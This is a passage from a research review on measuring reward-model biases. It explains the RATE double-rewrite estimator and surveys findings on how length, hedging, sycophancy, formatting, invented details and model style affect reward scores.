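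Their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), leaves the original's score out of the calculation. For a long response, GPT-4o writes a shorter version and then makes that version longer again. The estimate is the score of the second rewrite minus the score of the first. For a short response, GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the result, and the subtraction runs the other way. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. Leaving out the prompt, the estimate for one response is

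$$\hat\tau = \begin{cases} r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } W = 1, \\ r\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if } W = 0. \end{cases}$$

The average of the top line over the responses with the attribute estimates the ATT, and the average of the bottom line over the rest estimates the ATU. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by group size. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

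They illustrate the method with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words in the reviews that do, and none to the others. One review changed like this:

| Version | Opening | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some of…" | No | −5.6 |
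| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o also corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The typos in the original caused the whole difference, and neither rewrite has any.

### Why the errors cancel

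The argument for RATE divides a response into three parts: the attribute $W$; $Z$, which covers everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language; and $\xi$, which covers what rewriting may change by accident, such as spelling and grammar. RATE then needs two assumptions.

The score has to be a sum of two terms, $g(x, W, Z) + h(x, \xi)$, so that an accidental change's effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute or the topic. The attribute and the topic may interact, so extra length can raise the score more in answers about history than in answers about cooking.

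The errors must not depend on whether a rewrite adds or removes the attribute, or on what the earlier text looked like. Each rewrite must draw a new $\xi$ from the same distribution.

For a response that has the attribute, the first rewrite scores $g(x,0,Z) + m$ on average and the second scores $g(x,1,Z) + m$, where $m$ is the average value of $h$ after a rewrite. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels $m$ and leaves $g(x,1,Z) - g(x,0,Z)$, the effect of the attribute. With only one rewrite, the original's $h(x,\xi)$ stays in the calculation, and the estimate is wrong by $h(x,\xi) - m$. In the typo example, this error is −2.0.

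For a response that lacks the attribute, the one-rewrite error has the opposite sign, $m - h(x,\xi)$. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, but not if untidiness is correlated with the attribute. Suppose half of the reviews start with a vowel and each of those loses 2 points to typos, while the rest are clean. One rewrite then gives −2.0 for the first half and 0 for the second, for an ATE of −1.0. The naive estimate is −2.0, and RATE gives 0.

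Reber and colleagues prove from these assumptions that RATE is unbiased for the ATT, ATU and ATE if scores are bounded and the sample is random and contains both kinds of response. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many responses.

An accidental change also does no harm if it carries over from one rewrite to the next. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make a review start with a vowel, then changed that to "My ex-girlfriend" in the next rewrite. GPT-4o invented the breakup, but it appears in both texts that RATE compares.

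### Tests with a known answer

In the full typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelt words. The more typos they added, the more negative the naive and one-rewrite estimates became, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

They also used a small sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, in place of a reward model. It estimates how likely a film review is to be positive, so length should have little effect on its output. They built samples of about 9,000 reviews each, in which length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate rose as the link grew stronger. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the one-rewrite estimate drifted further below zero as the link strengthened, while the RATE estimate did not.

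A third experiment measured how helpfulness affects the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM, using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with human ratings. The experiment varied the link between helpfulness and complexity in the data. The true effect is unknown, but it should stay the same as the link changes. The naive estimate increased, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant.

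Typos are an easy case for RATE. GPT-4o corrects them on the first pass and should not reintroduce them, so the error is the same in both directions. The experiment therefore confirms that RATE works when its assumptions hold. They may not hold for length or helpfulness, because a rewriter may make different unintended changes when it shortens a text than when it lengthens one.

### Is length bias an artefact?

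Reber and colleagues then tested three openly available reward models on film reviews, HelpSteer and ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from Reddit. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. The software company NCSOFT had built one of the models to correct several suspected biases in another, including a preference for length. RATE's estimates suggest that NCSOFT's model had improved less than the naive estimates indicated, and that it may have begun to penalise complexity.

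They conclude that the "length bias" reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. To show how such an artefact can arise, their appendix lists ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, half of them originally short and half long. The table gives the average scores and the estimates calculated from them.

| Answers that began | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | One-rewrite estimate | RATE |
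|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter) | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer) | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Eight answers are far too few to measure an effect, but the first row is still informative. Lengthening the short answers raised their scores, and shortening them again removed very little of the gain. Reber and colleagues would attribute the gain to GPT-4o tidying up careless Reddit prose. One original, for example, begins in lower case and has "first" twice in a row.

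The first rewrite may also have added information that the second kept. In one example, a short answer about solid-state drives lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage without explaining it. The final version, which is supposed to be short again, explains that the drives come in smaller sizes than hard disks and suit compact devices. If the extra facts raised the score, RATE correctly excludes them from the effect of length. But the second rewrite may also be longer than the original, in which case RATE would compare a long text with a medium one and understate the effect of going from short to long.

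Other tests give reasons not to dismiss length bias. When Zhou and colleagues made the worse answer longer, 38% of one reward model's correct verdicts were reversed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite on other evaluators and still found a preference for the wordier version in about 60% of pairs. That figure measures how often the longer text wins, while RATE's estimate averages how much higher it scores, so the two results are compatible if the score differences are small. The safest conclusion is that naive estimates exaggerate the effect of length, by an amount that depends on the reward model and on what the rewriter adds.

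### When errors depend on direction

Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives 1.5 points for a particular fact. Every original answer contains the fact and scores 4.5. The rewriter drops the fact whenever it shortens a text and adds only padding when it lengthens one, so lengthening a shortened text does not restore the fact.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | One-rewrite estimate | RATE |
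|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 4.5 | Longer, fact kept, 4.5 | Shorter, fact lost, 3.0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Long, 4.5 | Shorter, fact lost, 3.0 | Longer, fact still missing, 3.0 | +1.5 | 0 |

The responses that began short now show a false length effect of +1.5. Using one rewrite instead only moves this error to the responses that began long. If the two groups are the same size, both methods give an ATE of 0.75 even though length has no effect.

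A large gap between the ATT and the ATU is a warning sign of this kind of error, which affects only one group. But the two effects can also really differ, as in the example with headings.

Something similar happened in Reber and colleagues' own samples. One helpful HelpSteer answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety, and ArmoRM scored it 0.164. Asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. GPT-4o could not recover the summary from those five words, and in its second rewrite it asked for more details about the pills, which scored 0.040. For this answer, the one-rewrite estimate of helpfulness's effect is +0.117, and RATE's is −0.007. In another of the eight published helpfulness samples, GPT-4o's second rewrite also replaced the answer with a generic reply. RATE's low estimates for helpfulness may therefore come partly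 from answers that the rewriter couldn't restore.

Language models seem to be worse at removing an attribute than at adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 50 pairs of responses and had GPT-5-mini add behaviours to some responses and remove them from others. Two judges then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each edit changed the intended behaviour and nothing else.

| Instructions to the rewriter | Judge | Adding | Removing |
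|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the behaviour | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Add or remove the behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| The same, with the relevant passages quoted | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| The same, with the relevant passages quoted | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

Quoting the passages that the rewriter should edit removed most of the difference. That procedure also kept only behaviours that were clearly present in one response and weak or absent in the other, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out hard cases. The scores could also be too high, because GPT-5-mini rated its own edits in half of the table.

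He and colleagues trained a language model to propose behaviours that a reward model favours, then tested each proposal by rewriting responses to add or remove the behaviour. They report the results for additions and removals separately. For the reward model FsfairX, adding the behaviour raised the score for 65% of the proposals from the best version of the language model, and removing it lowered the score for 59%. Only 48% passed both tests, so a researcher who tested only additions would have accepted many behaviours whose removal did not lower the score.

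### What the rewriter brings with it

When a test rewrites human text once to change an attribute, it also changes the provenance, because a person wrote the original and GPT-4o wrote the rewrite. A reward model that favours GPT-4o's style would then seem to respond to whatever attribute was changed. RATE largely avoids this by comparing two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten. The match is only approximate, because one text has been rewritten once and the other twice.

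The drawback of this protection is that RATE measures the effect of length on text in GPT-4o's style, which could differ from the effect on the original text if the effects of length and style on reward aren't additive. Suppose a reward model adds one point for length, but only when the text is tidy. For untidy forum posts, the true effect of length is zero, but RATE estimates it as 1.0 because GPT-4o tidies every post before the comparison. The problem is probably smaller for chatbot answers, which tend to be tidy already.

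A program can add bold type or headings without changing the wording, but changing length, tone or jargon requires a rewriter. Shin and Sala use both fixed transformations, like adding bold type or headings, and rewrites by a language model.

### Checking the rewrites

Faulty rewrites limit the accuracy of an estimate, no matter how many are collected. Shin and Sala derive an upper bound on the error in their estimate of how a panel of judges responds to surface changes. The bound is proportional to $(\rho + \epsilon)/\lambda$, where $\epsilon$ is sampling error, $\rho$ is systematic error and $\lambda$ is the strength of the response. Collecting more pairs reduces only $\epsilon$. If the response is weak, even small systematic errors can obscure it.

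Researchers mostly check whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Shin and Sala discard rewrites that fail automatic tests. A program can easily confirm, for example, that every number in the original is still there. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a finance paper that rewrites earnings call transcripts, uses a language model to score both versions for confidence, sentiment and strength of guidance, and to flag any invented figures. The judge is another copy of Llama 3 70B, the model that does the rewriting, so it may miss errors that the model tends to make.

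*Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), which changes the politeness of prompts, relies on a similarity score instead. The original and rewritten prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.932, where 1 means that their numerical representations point in the same direction. A score that high can rule out a complete change of topic, but it is weak evidence that the rewrite kept every fact. RM-Bench's one-word change from "superposition" to "entanglement", for example, would probably lower the score very little.

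A rewrite can also fail to change the attribute. GPT-4o was asked to make an account of Jesus at the well less helpful but seems to have returned it unchanged, and the original and both rewrites scored 0.15391. Including such cases pulls the estimated effect toward zero. Sometimes the attribute doesn't apply to the text. After one rewrite to change its sentiment and another to change it back, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for these cases by eye and dropped datasets in which they were common. For an attribute such as length, it also helps to count the words in all three versions to check whether the second rewrite returns to the original length.

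Other features of style should stay the same, and simple counts of headings, lists, bold type and typos can show whether they did. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for instance, aimed for roughly equal lengths when they added jargon. But counts can miss changes in content. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the rewriter had to add a question asking which kind of wave the user meant. It put this question in place of an irrelevant one about waves on the moon, and the score rose from −4.2 to −1.7. Removing a similar request from a better answer lowered the score by only 0.3, so much of the first change may have come from deleting the irrelevant question.

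Even a clean edit changes some wording along with the attribute, and evaluators may react to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore compare each edit with a plain paraphrase. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. They also repeated an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and style of writing, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with a paraphrase that changed about as many words. The method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

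The share of changed answers counts changes in either direction, so random reactions to wording add to it, whereas random increases and decreases tend to cancel in an average treatment effect. A paraphrase baseline is still useful for an average treatment effect, because rewriting may shift scores systematically. If paraphrasing a response without changing the attribute raises the average score by 0.3, most of a one-rewrite estimate of 0.4 for adding the attribute comes from the rewriting itself. The equivalent test for RATE is to paraphrase each response twice and compare the scores of the two paraphrases, which should differ by about zero on average.

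Repeating the experiment with a second rewriter shows how much the result depends on the choice of rewriter. If the length effect is 0.4 with rewrites by GPT-4o and 0.1 with rewrites by another model, at least one rewriter is changing something besides length, or the two are changing length by different amounts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the rewriters change only length, since both models may drop facts when they shorten a text.

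These checks test only the causal claim, so the normative one needs separate evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people the same rewritten pairs they gave the evaluators and collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They argue that a good evaluator should favour the changed version about as often as people do.

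## Which surface features current reward models reward or penalise

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured five features of chatbot prose one at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. GPT-4o answered 100 queries for each feature, then rewrote each answer twice, once to exaggerate the feature and once to tone it down. Four reward models, all trained on the same collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, scored the two rewrites. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and human judges also compared them.

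Two measures summarise the results. Write $\Delta_i$ for the exaggerated version's score minus the other version's score in pair $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most of the three human raters chose the exaggerated version and 0 if they did not. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

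Skew is how often the evaluator favours the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and a reward model chooses it in the other 50. Both have a skew of 50%, but the model's miscalibration is 100% because it disagrees with people on every pair.

| Feature exaggerated | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
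|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human figure | About 50% | 40.6% |

The miscalibration for length is a bound calculated from the published average over all five features, 39.4%.

People chose the structured version about as often as the reward models did, but chose the jargon version less than half as often as the models did. Without the human column, structure would look like the worst bias and jargon would look harmless. Given how often each chose jargon, people and the reward models would disagree on about 49% of the jargon pairs if their choices were unrelated. They actually disagreed on over 50%, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which of these answers people would like.

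Noise in the human votes limits how low miscalibration can go. The published agreement rates imply that the vote was unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. But three of the researchers cast the vagueness votes, and they knew what the study was testing.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The reward models' skew on jargon is close to that rate, so the surprising result is people's low rate of choosing jargon in the rewritten pairs. One likely explanation is confounding, because technical vocabulary in ordinary data often comes with a more expert answer, whereas the rewrites added only the vocabulary.

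### Length: from reward to penalty

Fein and colleagues tested length on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where a longer answer can still be correct. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct attempt (171 words on average) and one incorrect attempt (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct answer more verbosely, averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often before and after the rewrite.

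| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (Allen Institute) | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct answers from wrong ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from rewarding the longer answer. The four newer models instead favour the shorter answer. The Allen Institute's model preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time when the correct one was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise. Fein and colleagues think that developers who curated their training data to remove the old preference for length overcorrected.

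That explanation is plausible, but the test has no answers that are both verbose and wrong. If the newer models penalise length, they should be better at choosing a concise correct answer over a verbose wrong one, but if they just process long solutions poorly, they should be worse at it. The rewriter was also a small model, so it may have introduced mistakes into some of the verbose answers.

### Why studies of length disagree

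The same Allen Institute model lost 38% of its correct verdicts when Zhou and colleagues lengthened the worse answer, so it seems to reward length in that test and penalise it in Fein and colleagues' test. Fein and colleagues' other measurements disagree too, as the table shows. The first three columns of figures are correlations between reward and length, and the last is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct maths answer became verbose.

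| Reward model | All prompts pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within a prompt, AlpacaEval | Within a question, GSM8K | Verbose maths answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.61 | +0.17 | +0.30 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.02 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.47 | +0.09 | −0.02 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.30 | +0.07 | −0.01 | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −25.0 |

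Each column estimates a different quantity. The pooled correlation compares answers to different prompts. If essay requests get long answers with high scores and greetings get short answers with low scores, the correlation is positive even if the reward model never favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much reward a policy would gain by writing longer answers.

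The within-prompt correlations compare 64 answers to the same prompt, as best-of-N selection does, which makes them more relevant to training, but they are still observational. A longer answer to an everyday request may contain more useful advice, while a longer answer to a maths problem may result from confused reasoning. The last column holds correctness fixed, but its longer answers are almost three times the length of the originals, a much larger difference than between most pairs of samples.

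A high skew is also compatible with RATE's small estimates for length. If a reward model scores the longer version 0.01 points higher in 60 of 100 pairs and 0.01 points lower in the other 40, the skew is 60% and the average effect is 0.002 points.

The size of the skew also depends on the baseline, since 60.1% is ten percentage points above neutrality but 26 points above the human figure. People in other studies, including Wu and Aji's crowd workers, often preferred longer answers. The difference probably lies in what the extra words contain. GPT-4o was told to make answers longer and change nothing else, which favours padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a paper on a test of chatbot verbosity, summarises earlier research in which longer answers won mainly because they carried more information. Someone who wants thorough answers and dislikes padding would prefer the longer answers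 in that research and the shorter ones in the GPT-4o comparison.

Liu and colleagues ranked features such as length, formatting and confidence by their influence on five reward models' scores, and found that the ranking changed with both the model and the test set. He and colleagues found signs that one model, RM-Mistral-7B, favours plain answers without digressions, but also signs that it favours padding. Both could be true on different prompts.

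### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of expressed uncertainty by comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that began "The answer is". They argue that a reward model should score a direct correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer.

All five reward models often broke this rule. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a direct wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. The table gives the drop for each model and the results on agreement with the user.

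| Reward model | Accuracy lost through hedging (points) | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 43.1% | 84.0% |

On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the Llama-based Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. In over 99% of cases, it also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

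On questions where the Skywork model had ranked a wrong answer above the correct one, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 87% of the time. A penalty for hedging would be easier to defend if it appeared only when the model ranked the correct answer higher. The one clear exception among the newer models was the Allen Institute's, which preferred the direct version only 23.5% of the time on questions that had especially plausible wrong answers and that it had ranked wrongly.

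In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. The correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model had identified the correct answer ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model. The reward for sounding confident was therefore at best loosely related to the reward model's ability to answer the question.

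### Agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. A reward model that didn't change its ranking would therefore agree with wrong suggestions 0% of the time and with correct ones 100% of the time.

In the table above, agreement with wrong suggestions ranged from 23.7% to 63.3%. The Allen Institute's model agreed with nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, so it followed the user rather than the answer it had previously scored highest. DeBERTa agreed with right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Agreement also varied by subject. The Llama-based Skywork model sided with the user's wrong answer 51.0% of the time on multiple-choice maths but 11.7% on the questions with plausible wrong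 answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, and made the answers more validating. People disagree about how much validation is welcome, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong regardless of who suggested it. Judges were more susceptible to validation than reward models were, choosing the more agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

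Reward models also responded to the order of the options in a question. When Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in a sentence, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy on maths differed by 24.3 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On another set of questions, the order did not affect the model's accuracy.

### Searching for biases nobody has listed

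All these tests start with a feature that researchers already suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to look for new biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it more often than not.

The search begins with prompts on a single topic, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories. Six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model reads the scored answers and proposes features that might explain high scores. Another model edits answers to add each feature, and the search keeps the features that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge. A language model then writes four variations on each remaining feature, and the cycle repeats for five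 rounds.

One search, on questions about politics, reached an odd result by this route:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers the edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling mistakes | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first idea came from a typo in one sampled answer. None of the sampled answers had triple spacing, so a search that only compared existing answers could not have found it.

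When a search tries hundreds of features, some can look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining features on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies, and corrected for the number of features tested. They also removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of them passed for both the reward model and the judge. Passing required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters.

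For questions about events that never happened, the search also proposed adding a short quotation from a named official. In one example, an answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewriter added a denial from an invented editor. Wang and colleagues then broadened the feature to cover any specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the edited answer only 15.6% of the time.

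To save money, the study compared original answers with a single rewrite, so accidental improvements by the rewriter could contribute to the measured effects. Agreement between three rewriters makes this less worrying, and such improvements can hardly explain the effect of triple spacing, which leaves every word in place. More seriously, the search can't find a bias that the judge shares. Since the judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favoured agreeable answers even more than people did, such a search could easily miss flattery.

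A bias may also matter only on some prompts. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model favoured just one of seven formatting features, bold type, on a broad mix of 512 prompts. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A policy that never writes triple spaces can't earn the reward for them, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict which behaviours will appear during training.

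### Which of these features are form

He and colleagues applied their explanation method to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and identified six suspected biases. They illustrate these with edits to one short answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The table classifies five of the six along with the features above. The classification is based on what the edits changed and is not the researchers' own.

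| Feature | Type | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spacing | Form | Only the spaces |
| List structure | Usually form | Layout, and sometimes the implied order |
| Polished wording | Form | "Expect" becomes "anticipate" |
| Padding | Form | The same point appears twice |
| Jargon | Mostly form | Wording, though a technical term can be more precise |
| Hedging or assertive wording | Mixed | Tone, and how sure the answer claims to be |
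| Flattery and validation | Mixed | Tone, and sometimes the position taken |
| Vagueness | Mixed | Wording, and which facts appear |
| A stated confidence range | Content | Adds "80–90% confidence", which the prompt doesn't support |
| Broader scope | Content | Adds other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | Content | A different answer wins |
| Invented details | Content | Adds false claims |

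Bharadwaj and colleagues' test of vagueness mixes content with form. They asked GPT-4o to cover more aspects of the topic in little detail, then to go deeper into the most relevant one, so the two versions contain different facts. A reader who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the vague version. In the published example, the vague answer is also a series of labelled points, so the reward models' strong preference for structure may explain part of the effect.

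Sycophancy can be a matter of form, such as a warmer tone, or content, such as endorsing the user's opinion, depending on the test. Fein and colleagues kept the plain wording of the candidate answers the same with and without the user's suggestion, so writing style can't explain a preference for the user's wrong answer.

The type of feature determines what a good result looks like. If extra spacing or padding raises the score, the reward model should become less sensitive to it. The reward model should become more sensitive to invented quotations, because ignoring them would leave false claims unpenalised. Whether it should become more or less sensitive to a hedge depends on whether the hedge tells the reader anything.

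## Whether reward models favour text from particular language models

A reward model receives a prompt and a response but no information about who wrote it. It can still favour one source by rewarding wording and formatting common in that source's answers. Suppose Model A opens 40% of its answers with "Certainly!" and Model B only 5%, and raters prefer Model A's answer in 70% of pairs because it is more accurate. When only one answer in a pair opens with "Certainly!", that answer wins about 67% of the time, even if the word has no effect on raters. A reward model trained on these pairs can lower its training loss by rewarding the word.

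Such habits are hard to suppress. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell four open models apart, and it was right 96.3% of the time. When they told the models to write plain text without formatting, a classifier still identified the model 91.4% of the time. Classifiers trained on one collection of prompts were also right at least 88% of the time on three others, so a reward model that learned to use these habits as a shortcut in training could keep using them on new prompts.

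In some datasets, the model that wrote an answer almost perfectly predicts whether the answer was chosen. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, describe one in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers and a 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the rejected ones. In their own experiments, they paired chosen answers from GPT-4o with rejected answers from the model they were training. A linear classifier could separate the two groups by a wide margin, and the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. When both answers came from the model being trained, the loss fell gradually. These experiments used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so they show that the shortcut exists in the data but not that a reward model would learn it.

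### Reward models and their own base models

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers from their base model, the language model they were built from. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and scored the answers with reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Because reward models use different scales, the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks, then calculated each language model's average rank.

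The researchers could not make the eight models' answers equally good, so they compared the reward models with each other. Suppose Llama-based reward models rank Llama's answers 3.0 on average, where 1 is best, and Tulu's answers 2.5, while Tulu-based reward models rank them 3.6 and 2.1. Both groups rank Tulu's answers higher, perhaps because they are better, but the Llama-based group places Llama's answers 0.6 positions higher than the Tulu-based group does. A difference in quality that affects both groups' rankings equally can't explain that gap.

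The real gaps were small but statistically significant, and were in the expected direction for all three families. They remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. The preference data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tulu's data, which include answers written by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

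This comparison controls for quality only if all the reward models judge it equally well. A reward model may inherit its base model's gaps in knowledge as well as its stylistic preferences. If Llama has learned the wrong date for a battle, a reward model built on Llama may overlook the error in Llama's answers, while one built on Qwen catches it. Malik and colleagues found that abilities seem to carry over from base model to reward model. Trained on the same data, a reward model built on Qwen 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on maths, and one built on the similarly sized Llama 8B Instruct scored 61.7%.

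A preference for a base model's answers matters most when a reward model compares answers from different language models. During reinforcement learning, all the answers come from one policy, so a constant bonus for that policy's style raises every score equally and doesn't change which answers training reinforces. The preference affects training only if some answers show the style more strongly than others.

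A policy seems to improve more in training when the reward model is matched to it. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on data that included Tulu's preference pairs raised this average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on Llama 8B Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, although they had scored higher on the reward model test. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may be part of the reason, but the experiment didn't isolate style from the other differences between the base models.

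### Text that one model finds unusually likely

Fein and colleagues measured resemblance to a particular model's writing without asking who had written the text. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For model $m$, prompt $x$ and response $y$, they compute the average log probability per byte:

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

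This is the negative cross-entropy, so higher values mean the text is more predictable to the model. Dividing by bytes makes the values comparable across models that split text into tokens differently.

The measure can't be used alone, because a plain, conventional sentence is predictable to every language model. Fein and colleagues therefore subtract the median value for a panel $\mathcal{P}$ of other models:

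$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \in \mathcal{P} \setminus \{m\}} s_p(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a Gemma model gives a familiar proverb −0.10 and the other models' median is also −0.10. The proverb is predictable, but the difference is zero, so it isn't especially Gemma-like. If Gemma gives another response −0.50 and the median is −0.60, the difference is +0.10. This response is less predictable for Gemma than the proverb is, but more predictable for Gemma than for the other models.

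The researchers used ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 4,800 responses written by 24 language models. They calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward.

| Reward model | Average size of the ten correlations |
|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.11 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.09 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.08 |

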